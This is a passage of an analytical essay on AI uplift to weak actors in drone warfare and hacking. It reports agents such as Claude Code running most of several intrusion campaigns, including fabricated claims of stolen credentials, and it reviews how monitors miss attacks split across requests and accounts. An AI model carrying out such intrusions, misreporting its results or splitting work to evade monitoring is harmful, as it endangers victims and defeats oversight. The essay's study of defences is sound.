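The number of drones per pilot is a misleading measure of whether autonomy has removed the need for trained crews. A typical Swarmer mission has a planner and a navigator as well as an operator, and somebody also has to charge, arm and repair the drones. A group that replaces ten pilots with one operator and nine technicians still needs ten people, though technicians may be easier to find.

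An army could test whether software can replace skill by giving one group of recruits a week of training and software that controls several drones, giving another group months of ordinary pilot training, and setting both the same mission. The software would have replaced skill if the first group did as well with fewer people in total, including planners and technicians. Ukraine could run a simpler version of this test on its cargo flights by publishing deliveries per crew member before and after the Da Vinci Wolves adopted the new system.

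For armed groups, the most convincing sign that software had taken over coordination would be a short interval between a group's first drone and its first large coordinated attack. The FLA may have needed 20 months to prepare for the Gao attack. If a new group managed something similar in two months, with three or four people and few drones lost in training, that would be hard to explain without software, unless the group had hired experienced pilots. Recovered drones could settle the question if they contained a program that let them divide up targets.

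The effect of losing pilots would also help show how much of the coordination software handles. If a government killed or captured most of a group's pilots and the group's coordinated attacks continued at the same rate, software was probably doing the coordinating. If the attacks stopped for months while the group trained replacements, the coordination still depended on people.

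## What AI agents have done with ordinary hacking tools

Hacking is almost entirely software work. It doesn't require explosives, drones or territory to train in, so most of the shortages that hold back armed groups don't apply. If AI can do a skilled team's work for a weak actor in any kind of attack, it should be able to do so in hacking.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

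Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work of breaking in and collecting data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. At the midpoints of those ranges, the person supplied about 4% of the working time and could in principle have supervised 25 such jobs at once. By comparison, the Ukrainian unit that is short of drone pilots assigns five drones to one person.

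The 80 to 90% figure is rough, because counting steps, hours or requests would give different answers. But Claude clearly worked alone for long stretches, since the operation sustained several requests a second at its peak, far more than a person could type.

The group relied mostly on open-source programs that security professionals use to test networks, and wrote its own code mainly to connect them to Claude. Its software divided the operation into small tasks for sub-agents, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic concludes that hacking ability increasingly comes from orchestrating common tools rather than from technical innovation, which matches the coordination view of cheap weapons.

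Claude also made things up, claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Anthropic considers these false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. People also approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in and choosing which data to take.

Like the strike on Abqaiq, GTG-1002's campaign is mainly evidence of what a state can do, so it is less useful for judging weak actors. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which was well resourced and seems to have passed its access on to other teams. Anthropic wrote that less experienced groups could "now potentially" carry out attacks of this kind, but in November 2025 that was still a forecast.

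### A study of 832 banned accounts

Seven months later, Anthropic's researchers published broader evidence in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). They studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

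Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the actor was, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added theirs so that an account with no known victim could still score above zero. The score measures how worrying a case is, rather than how likely an attack is to succeed.

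GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques accounted for only about 7% of the variation in risk scores (r = 0.27). Technical skill accounted for about 8% (r = 0.28), after the researchers removed the part of the score that measured skill. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

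The study doesn't establish that conclusion. One component of the score, which Anthropic designed, is the model's contribution, so an attacker who hands a whole operation to Claude will score highly on that component almost by definition. The researchers took skill out of the score before testing it, but they couldn't test orchestration in the same way because they had no measure of it across the accounts. As they point out, the ATT&CK catalogue has no entries for it. Their argument also relies heavily on GTG-1002, but its state sponsorship or its breaches of government systems could have raised its score.

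Anthropic also chose the accounts, which could make skill look less important than it is. People who are too unskilled to get much from Claude may leave too little detail to study, while the most skilled may avoid detection or use another model. A sample that leaves out both ends of the range will show a weaker correlation than the one among all attackers. The standard formula for this effect is

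r = Ru ÷ √(1 − R² + R²u²)

Here R is the correlation among all attackers, r is the correlation in the sample, and u is the spread of skill in the sample divided by the spread among all attackers. If R and u are both 0.5, r is 0.28, the same as Anthropic's figure. Nobody knows the real spread, but the correlation among all attackers could be much stronger than the weak one among banned accounts.

The narrower finding that a long list of techniques is a poor sign of danger holds up better. The highest-risk accounts stood out more for using AI inside networks they had already entered. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it to move between a victim's systems, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. That difference may partly reflect the scoring, which seems to give such activities extra weight.

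The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the increase, but they also saw more low- and mid-skilled people using Claude in live operations.

It is also debatable whether orchestration is separate from skill. GTG-1002 had to build its own scaffolding, which takes good programmers. If every attacker had to do that, attackers using AI would need software engineers instead of hackers, and weak actors are short of both. They would benefit much more if someone else built the scaffolding and gave it away.

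### Weak actors with ready-made scaffolding

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes free frameworks that have since reproduced much of the scaffolding GTG-1002 used. The company now says sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Several cases from 2026 test that claim.

The clearest example of a novice attacker is a young man whose activity the research group OALABS described in June. He broke into at least 14 companies with the AI agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. His instructions were often vague, and the agents supplied most of the technical knowledge. He probably paid little for them because he used copies taken from other people. He tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI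 Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, but the logs contain no evidence that he made any money.

His own mistakes exposed him. He ran the agents on someone else's server, and its owner found the files and gave them to the researchers, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions. In one, he had asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which included his full name.

In October, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge described a much more prolific attacker. According to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), this Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks and got into roughly 8% of them. Fagerland estimated that running the models cost $5,000, or about $50 per break-in and $4 per attempt.

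A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. At that speed, one person would need 2,300 hours to complete a hundred of them, more than a year of eight-hour working days. The hacker's own instructions were shorter than 100 Chinese characters.

It is hard to tell how skilled this hacker was. The instructions outlined preferred tactics, which a beginner might not have known. The agents were capable. After finding no weakness in one company's main application, they spent hours finding a less obvious way in. Fagerland, who has nearly 30 years of experience, said this was "not script kiddie stuff" (script kiddies are amateurs who run other people's programs).

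The damage is also unclear, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The tractor maker Deere, one of the victims, said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The appliance maker SharkNinja said its hacked site held only product support information. Fagerland discovered the campaign because the hacker had accidentally left an installation of Cairn, a free platform for running AI agents, visible on the internet. He found about two dozen installations of Cairn in malicious use.

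A French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 did more obvious harm. In spring 2026 the hacktivist, apparently working alone, attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model, so other people paid for the AI. The hacktivist took 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases and published a service that let people look up supporters of a political movement by name.

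Anthropic presents this as AI closing the gap between low-level hacktivists and professional groups. The hacktivist did a lot of work in a short time, including building several custom tools with Claude. But, like Anthropic's drone tests, the case doesn't measure uplift.

Another French speaker, known as frkoo, was one of several suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. Frkoo used ten cloud servers to collect leaked login details on a huge scale, and those details provided the way into most of the breaches linked to the alias. Like the novice, frkoo was careless, and left a server address and several passwords exposed.

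| Attacker | Background | Cost of the AI | Targets | Broken into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | State-sponsored group | Not reported | About 30 | A handful |
| The novice | Little skill | Probably little, since the access was stolen | Not reported | At least 14 |
| The Cairn user | Skill unclear | About $5,000 | More than 1,200 | More than 100 |
| GTG-50029 | Lone hacktivist | Little or nothing, since the keys were stolen | 42 | At least 14 |

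GTG-50029 got into at least a third of its targets and GTG-1002 into perhaps a sixth, but these rates are weak evidence of who was the better hacker. A think tank is usually easier to break into than a large technology company, and the models had improved between the two campaigns.

Skill still seems to make a difference. Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, probably based in Changsha, that included two computing undergraduates. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. With Claude, the group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which is much harder than breaking into a neglected website.

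### Google's fully automated attack

On 16 November 2026, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Russian-speaking hackers carried it out with a system named exploit_agent, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The title of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes such activity as crossing "a significant threshold". Otto reports that these tools can succeed on their own, but they gain speed and lose stealth, leaving plenty of traces for investigators.

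Whether this was the first fully automated attack depends on the definition. A month earlier, Fagerland had said that commercially available agents could complete an intrusion without human intervention, though a person had still written their instructions. For weak actors, access to such a system matters more. A team of experts might have spent months building exploit_agent, in which case the automated attack still depended on scarce skill. If anyone can download something similar, removing the last human approvals mostly saves a few minutes per target.

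### The attackers nobody sees

Most of the evidence about weak actors comes from people who made mistakes or used a service that its owner monitored. Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected logs that attackers left behind when using several companies' AI tools, which provide a partial check on Anthropic's data. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels appear in these logs, mostly using closed models, which are available only through the company that runs them. This supports Anthropic's claim that AI hacking has spread beyond experts.

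But Cisco Talos could study only the logs that hackers had exposed by accident, and careless people are probably less skilled on average. If half of all attackers who use AI were novices and half were experts, and novices were five times as likely to leave logs exposed, novices would make up 83% of the attackers researchers find this way. The known cases are good evidence that unskilled people can break into companies with AI, but they don't reliably indicate what share of attackers are unskilled.

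Attackers' reliance on closed models could also be temporary. The Cairn user appears to have combined Claude Code with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes open-weight models. If more attackers run such models themselves, Anthropic and its competitors will see less of this activity.

### Getting from a break-in to a profit

Criminals who break into a company still have to make money from it. The novice got into 14 companies but apparently didn't know how to profit from it, even after the agents suggested ways. The ShinyHunters affiliates had sales channels, a storefront and experience of extortion. They took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider, then posted stolen material on a public website to pressure the company to pay.

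Anthropic finds that people still choose the targets, review the results and turn stolen data into money. It adds that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious breaches. More autonomy makes an operation cheaper and larger, but not necessarily more harmful. Sceptics make a similar point about armed groups, whose results depended on organisational capacity as well as weapons.

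The comparison has limits, because some attackers need much less organisation than others. The hacktivist wanted to expose political opponents and didn't need a buyer or a ransom. Card records are also easier to sell than access to a company's network. In September the Israeli firm Gambit Security documented a series of AI-run attacks on 25 companies in which the attackers stole at least 600,000 card records, according to Claims Journal.

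### The British assessment

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps organisations defend themselves against hackers. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises its findings. Agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people do without them, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. But they exploited only known weaknesses, and their tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. They were also easy to detect, and the NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

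*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks shut down services, while others gave attackers a foothold from which to continue. The finding is valuable because the UK's National Cyber Security Centre learns about attacks from the organisations that suffer them and doesn't depend on attackers leaving their logs exposed. But the finding is a summary, and the rise in reported attacks may partly reflect better recognition of AI's involvement.

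Only three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Evidence of a rise may have arrived during November. Or existing hackers may have been switching to AI, which would make AI-assisted attacks increase much faster than attacks overall. In that case, AI would be changing how hackers work more than how much harm they do.

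Even if good practice would stop nearly all of these attacks, many organisations don't follow it. In *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, the security analyst Sanabria (2026) argues that there have long been more easy targets than attackers with time to exploit them. In an example from 2016, before generative AI, two criminals obtained more than 100,000 working logins and chose Uber as their main target. Police arrested them before they could use more than a tiny fraction of the rest. If Sanabria is right, many badly defended organisations have been safe mainly because attackers didn't have time for them, and cheap agents remove that protection.

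At $4 an attempt, a hacker can make up for partial improvements in security by attacking more companies. If half of the vulnerable companies in the October campaign had fixed their sites, the hacker would have broken into about 50 instead of 100. Another 1,200 attempts, costing $5,000, would have brought the total back to 100. Each company that fixed its site would have protected itself, but the total harm would have fallen only if most of the others had done the same or the hacker had run out of targets. Armed groups usually lose a drone in each failed attack, so making up for better defences costs them more.

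In Anthropic's September report, GTG-50029 used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, against at least four sites. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that none of the operations in the report depended on an entirely novel technique, because a new flaw isn't necessarily a new technique. But website owners can't install an update for a flaw that nobody has reported.

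The British assessment describes what attackers did in the autumn, and models have improved since. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two models had just solved the hardest hacking test Britain's AI Security Institute has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The institute had planted no flaws in the test, so the models had to find unintentional ones. Attackers with models that good might be able to break into organisations that follow the NCSC's advice.

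### Whether these attacks were sophisticated

The NCSC's finding is evidence that the attacks were not technically difficult, but AI can still give weak actors some of the labor and expertise of a team of hackers. The October campaign shows that agents can do the hours of work for about $50 per break-in. The novice's case suggests that they can also supply a fair amount of expertise, at least against companies with ordinary weaknesses.

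Weak actors can now run some operations that once took a skilled team, particularly broad searches for badly defended targets. The evidence doesn't show a novice entering a well-defended organisation and staying there unnoticed, which is much of what governments pay skilled teams to do. The attacks so far fit the view that plain methods do most of the harm, but AI has made those methods far easier to repeat.

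### A trial with beginners and experts

An experiment could test whether AI agents replace expertise or mostly labour. Researchers would ask beginners and experienced testers to break into the same practice networks, some neglected and some run according to the NCSC's advice, and would give AI agents to half of each group. If beginners with agents did as well as unaided experienced testers on the well-run networks, the agents would have replaced expertise. If they did as well only on the neglected networks, the agents would mostly have replaced labour. Detecting an increase in the beginners' success rate from 10% to 30% would require about 60 beginners with agents and 60 without.

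The NCSC could also publish how many victims of AI-assisted attacks had followed its advice, and whether total attacks had increased. A rise in break-ins at well-run organisations by people with no record of hacking would be strong evidence that AI now gives weak actors more than extra hours of work.

Anthropic could test its claim about orchestration with the data it already has. Outside reviewers who didn't know the risk scores could rate, for each of the 832 accounts, how much of the work the user had automated and, separately, how skilled the user was. Anthropic could then check which rating better predicted confirmed break-ins, an outcome that doesn't depend on how the company designed its score.

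## Whether checks on single tools can catch a harmful combination

Security testers also use most of the programs that appeared in the hacking cases. If the harm comes from how someone combines such programs, checking them one at a time may do little to prevent it. AI companies have faced this problem only recently, but export officials have dealt with it for decades with missile and drone parts.

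### Why a plan can fail a test that its parts pass

Suppose an office has promised a colleague who hates surprise parties never to throw her one. One morning somebody books the meeting room for one o'clock, somebody orders a cake, and somebody asks her to drop by the room at five past. The receptionist, the baker and the colleague each receive an ordinary request, and only a person who knew about all three would object. The same requests would break no promise if the room were for a budget meeting, or if the cake arrived after she had gone home. Whether they break the promise depends on the purpose and order of the whole plan, which nobody can discover by checking one request alone.

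If a harmful plan and a harmless one consist of the same parts, any rule that checks one part at a time must either allow both plans or block both, however carefully it inspects each part. But if harmful plans need something that harmless plans rarely use, a check on that one thing can work well. Whether single-part checks fail therefore depends partly on how much harmful and harmless plans overlap in practice.

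The overlap between harmless and harmful uses of AI is large. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) and Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, showed that people can divide harmful work among requests that each seem harmless or models that each behave safely.

### Ordinary parts in recovered drones

Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, has taken apart Shahed-type drones that fell in Ukraine. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a joint study with the organisation, describes nearly 2,000 components from 20 of these drones. Investigators identified the brand of more than 1,400, and all but 15 of those came from companies outside Russia and Iran. A Chinese company made one part in January 2023, and Ukraine recovered the drone containing it in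 April.

Investigators also sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests to trace parts from missiles and drones. Companies and governments often replied that no export control had applied at the time of sale. Very few of the Shahed parts seem to meet the threshold of the Missile Technology Control Regime, the main agreement between governments on missile exports. Hayes points out that the explosive charge may be a drone's only military part, and that users often fit it just before launch. An inspector who examines the drone before then may see only a large model aircraft.

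Those drones belonged to states, but the Houthis' supplies look similar. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* covers more than 800 parts from shipments seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (AlTaher, 2026) reports that only 5% came from Iran. That figure probably describes where the brands are based, which isn't always where the part was made. The Century Foundation reports that some traders who bring parts to Yemen may not know they are carrying anything illicit.

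Organising the parts still left evidence, because they carried codes showing which weapon each belonged to, so that people in Yemen could assemble them. The missile names were also Iranian rather than Houthi. A customs officer who found a single chip would have learned almost nothing, but investigators with hundreds of labelled parts could link the shipment to at least a dozen weapon systems, as The Jerusalem Post reports. Such evidence doesn't always survive. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, found that somebody had deliberately damaged many of the markings on parts from Russian drones.

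### The buyer in Moscow

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case that joins the two fields. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. They included German instruments for measuring magnetic fields, several thousand solar wafers for spacecraft, and oxygen systems for aircrews. Claude looked for suppliers and intermediaries, drafted requests for quotes in three languages and helped compare prices for about 40 items per tender. Anthropic calls such requests "individually mundane", and a clerk at any import company might make the same ones.

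Together the requests served a plan to get European goods around trade controls. The buyer had Claude draft briefings for a director that named the controls and explained how the goods would avoid them. Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the account, but the briefings must have made the purpose much easier to establish, and a more discreet buyer would have left less evidence. The case shows that the requests could pass as ordinary business. It gives much less evidence about whether the scheme worked, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the goods reached Russia.

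### Judging a session or an account as a whole

The obvious remedy is to look at more than one request before deciding. Suppose a check flags 5% of requests in harmful projects and 1% in honest projects, every project takes 30 requests, and the flags are independent.

| When the company acts | Harmful projects caught | Honest projects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| After one flag | 79% | 26% |
| After two flags | 45% | 3.6% |

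A check that rarely catches a single harmful request can work fairly well over a whole project, for the same reason that a group that attacks often enough will eventually succeed. But flags add up for honest people too, and an honest security tester would be flagged far more than 1% of the time. The calculation also assumes that all 30 requests come from one account. If they come from ten accounts that the company can't connect, acting after two flags on the same account would catch only about 7% of harmful projects.

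In 2025, Brown and colleagues tested a defence that kept each user's most suspicious requests and judged them together. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random harmful user above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the larger of two models as judge, the score rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the smaller model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Determined attackers could still increase false alarms considerably.

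A newer method reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of the text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small detector of this kind, trained on more than a million labelled pieces of agents' work. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the detector caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, against 72.7% for a large language model that read the text. It slowed the model's output by only 0.6% but needed an extra graphics processor.

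That makes constant checking practical, whereas having a second large model read everything is often too slow and expensive. But the 93.1% counts only recognisably harmful pieces, so we can't infer from it how the detector would do on a project like the Moscow buyer's, where hardly any piece is recognisably harmful. A false alarm in one session out of 20 would be unacceptable if each alarm meant a refusal, but it might be acceptable if it only triggered a closer look.

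### Comparing different people's conversations

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for work spread over several accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. Software then groups similar requests, regardless of who sent them. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst of it together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. The researchers tested this on simulated attacks built from standard hacking exercises and hidden among honest conversations.

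| Honest conversations for each harmful one | What the monitor looked at | Attacks caught | Honest conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Many accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Many accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | One conversation | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 | Many accounts | 85% | 4.3% |

Comparing accounts brings a modest but useful gain. With 100 honest conversations for each harmful one, it either caught 11 more attacks in every hundred or halved the number of wrongly refused users. It also caught attacks about a third earlier on the paper's measure. The ordinary monitor did better here than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract's figure, that the monitor catches such attacks only a fifth as often as older kinds, probably comes from a stricter limit on false alarms.

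Real traffic would be much harder to monitor. If ten attacks were hidden in a million conversations, a monitor with the rates in the fourth row would stop six or seven of them and wrongly refuse about 15,000 honest conversations, more than 2,000 for every attack stopped. Even that is probably optimistic, because Brown and colleagues found that the advantage shrank as the honest traffic grew. A trial on a company's real traffic that published both rates would be more useful than another simulation.

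The most encouraging result came from an exercise in which six people who fully understood how the monitor worked made more than 100,000 attempts against it over two months. People who changed accounts tended to reuse variants of their earlier attempts, so the monitor flagged them more often as related attempts accumulated. It also caught 82% of the sessions in which the attackers tried to deceive it. Orchestrating an attack seems to leave traces, much as organising the missile parts did, though Brown and colleagues accept that someone who works hard at concealment can still partly succeed.

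Most users would notice no delay, since only about 1% of requests wait for the full review. The larger drawback is the loss of privacy, because the monitor has to keep some conversations and compare each new one with what other users have written. Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, have good reasons to want a service that stores nothing, but a company can't look for patterns in conversations it hasn't kept. In one of Anthropic's cases, a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude used such a service to hide what the researchers were asking.

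### Signs that a machine is doing the work

A company could also focus less on what someone asks a model for and more on how they use it. Guru and colleagues describe signals Anthropic is developing to detect long chains of actions without human input, decisions by the AI about where to go next inside a network, and connected tools. GTG-1002, which made several requests a second, would presumably have triggered most of them.

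Automation by itself is a poor sign of bad intent, because honest programmers also leave agents running for hours. Of the 832 banned accounts, 80% used Claude Code, but the choice of interface had no bearing on an account's risk. Automation is a more useful sign when combined with evidence of where the agent is working, such as inside a network that doesn't belong to the user. False alarms would mostly affect people who use agents heavily for legitimate work, and Guru and colleagues give no figures for how many false alarms there would be. An attacker could avoid these signals by approving each step by hand, but would lose much of the time that an agent saves.

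### Knowing who is asking

A request to search a bank's website for flaws may be identical whether it comes from a tester the bank hired or from a criminal. One answer is to check who is making the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme of this kind in February. Vetted defenders get fewer refusals when they look for flaws, analyse malicious software or test repairs, but OpenAI still blocks requests such as stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems. The programme has three levels, and OpenAI reserves its most permissive model for specialised work under stronger verification. Anthropic has a similar programme.

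Vetting lets a company keep its tools available to defenders while being stricter with everyone else. It fails if a vetted person turns to crime or loses control of their account, and OpenAI requires phishing-resistant logins to reduce the second risk. It also burdens people who can't easily prove what they do, such as students or volunteers who maintain a small charity's computers. Vetting would not have stopped the Moscow buyer, because writing business emails doesn't require vetted access.

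Vetting and account checks both rely on each account belonging to one person. Anthropic found an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A check on that account would have treated them all as one user.

One proposal, identity for agents, is meant to address part of this problem. Each agent would carry a credential naming a person or company responsible for it, and would show it to the websites and services it used. In the office example, the receptionist and the baker could then have learned that they were dealing with the same person. The idea seems sensible but has much less evidence behind it than monitoring. Stolen credentials would point to the wrong person, as the stolen keys used by the hacktivist GTG-50029 did. Services would also have to turn away agents without credentials, and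 honest users who need anonymity, such as journalists, would lose some of it.

### Sharing warnings

In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform for researchers in unsupported countries. The operator returned within days and later routed the platform's biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. A ban by one company can therefore move the work to another. Anthropic also told the affected AI companies and government authorities what it had found, which gave them a chance to look for the same customer.

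Sharing warnings works only among companies that act on them. It can also harm an honest user, because one company's mistaken suspicion may lead the others to refuse the user, who may never learn why.

Governments have the same problem with parts. XCEPT, a research programme on conflict across borders, reports that only a coordinated response by many states could meaningfully constrain the Houthis' weapons programme. The United Nations reports that the Security Council asked its experts on Yemen for advice on dual-use parts and on sharing information. It also reports that at a later meeting the United States linked China to the Houthis' supplies, which China denied. The two countries therefore seem unlikely to exchange customs records soon.

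### Distributors, end uses and scarce inputs

Even ordinary parts may pass through only a few suppliers. When Conflict Armament Research traced parts from different manufacturers, it found that many had gone through the same few large distributors. A distributor that sells to many buyers could notice an odd combination of orders that no single manufacturer would see. Hayes notes, however, that distributors usually lack the information that would reveal a suspicious purchase, though manufacturers often have it.

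Western governments have drawn up a Common High Priority List of goods that Russia's arms industry wants. It covered more than 90% of the parts in the investigators' sample, but a list that includes nearly everything in a drone also includes many parts used in other machines. It has the same problem as a monitor with a high catch rate and too many false alarms. The list is a guide for sellers rather than a ban, and checking every buyer of a cheap component can cost more than the sale is worth. Hayes thinks its greatest weakness is that companies outside the participating countries make many of the simpler parts.

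Hayes proposes controlling how parts are used rather than the parts themselves. An exporter would need a licence for any item, listed or not, if it learned or had reason to suspect that the buyer intended a prohibited use. This rule is at least based on the buyer's purpose, which a check on parts must miss, according to the logical argument. But it depends on what the seller knows, and the Moscow buyer told sellers as little as possible about the real customers.

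If an attack needs an input that has no substitute, such as explosives, a check on that input alone avoids most of these difficulties. Few honest people buy military explosives, so the check catches a large share of harmful plans and inconveniences hardly anyone else. Hacking requires no closely comparable input, except perhaps access to the strongest models.

### What single checks still achieve

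Checks on single parts can still help by making the parts harder to get or forcing people to use worse ones. In a Russian cruise missile made in 2024, investigators found that only 29% of the parts dated 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those dated 2023. This looks like a costly adjustment to sanctions, though it is only one missile and Russia may have wanted to make more of its own parts anyway. An armed group can't build a chip industry, but it needs far fewer chips than Russia does, so imperfect controls may still let through all it wants.

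Refusals by AI models have had a similar effect. A researcher working on dangerous bird flu strains used Claude for weeks from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic's filters blocked this research on its better models, so the researcher did all the work on its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these gave mainly clerical help with data and study design. The company is judging its own safeguards, but these models were clearly less capable than its best. The filters didn't stop the researcher, who had no proven intention to do harm, but checking single requests sharply reduced the help available.

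### Models that anyone can download

All the checks on AI described so far, apart from identity for agents, depend on a company that runs the model. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no such company is involved, and the user can remove any filter that came with the model. Some users combine private models with company-run ones. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese researcher who used both Claude and a private model while building software to plan attacks on air defences, so Anthropic could observe only part of the work.

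Provider-side checks therefore matter most while the models that companies host are clearly better than the ones people can download. Once a downloadable model can do a particular job, a user refused by Anthropic or OpenAI needs little more than a suitable computer to do it anyway. How long the checks delay misuse depends on how fast downloadable models improve. Strict checks may even shorten the delay for some jobs by giving people a reason to switch sooner to models they run themselves.

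Hardening the targets doesn't depend on who runs the model or how the attacker combined the tools. Once an owner repairs a known flaw in a website, the site resists attacks through that flaw whether the agent is Claude or a private copy of another model, and the owner doesn't have to read anybody's conversations to make the repair. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations to get its vetted access, from volunteers who maintain free software to large companies, so that they could find such flaws before attackers did. But hardening does nothing about a buyer who doesn't break into anything, and it can't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows. It also puts the cost on people who have done nothing wrong, many of whom can't afford it.
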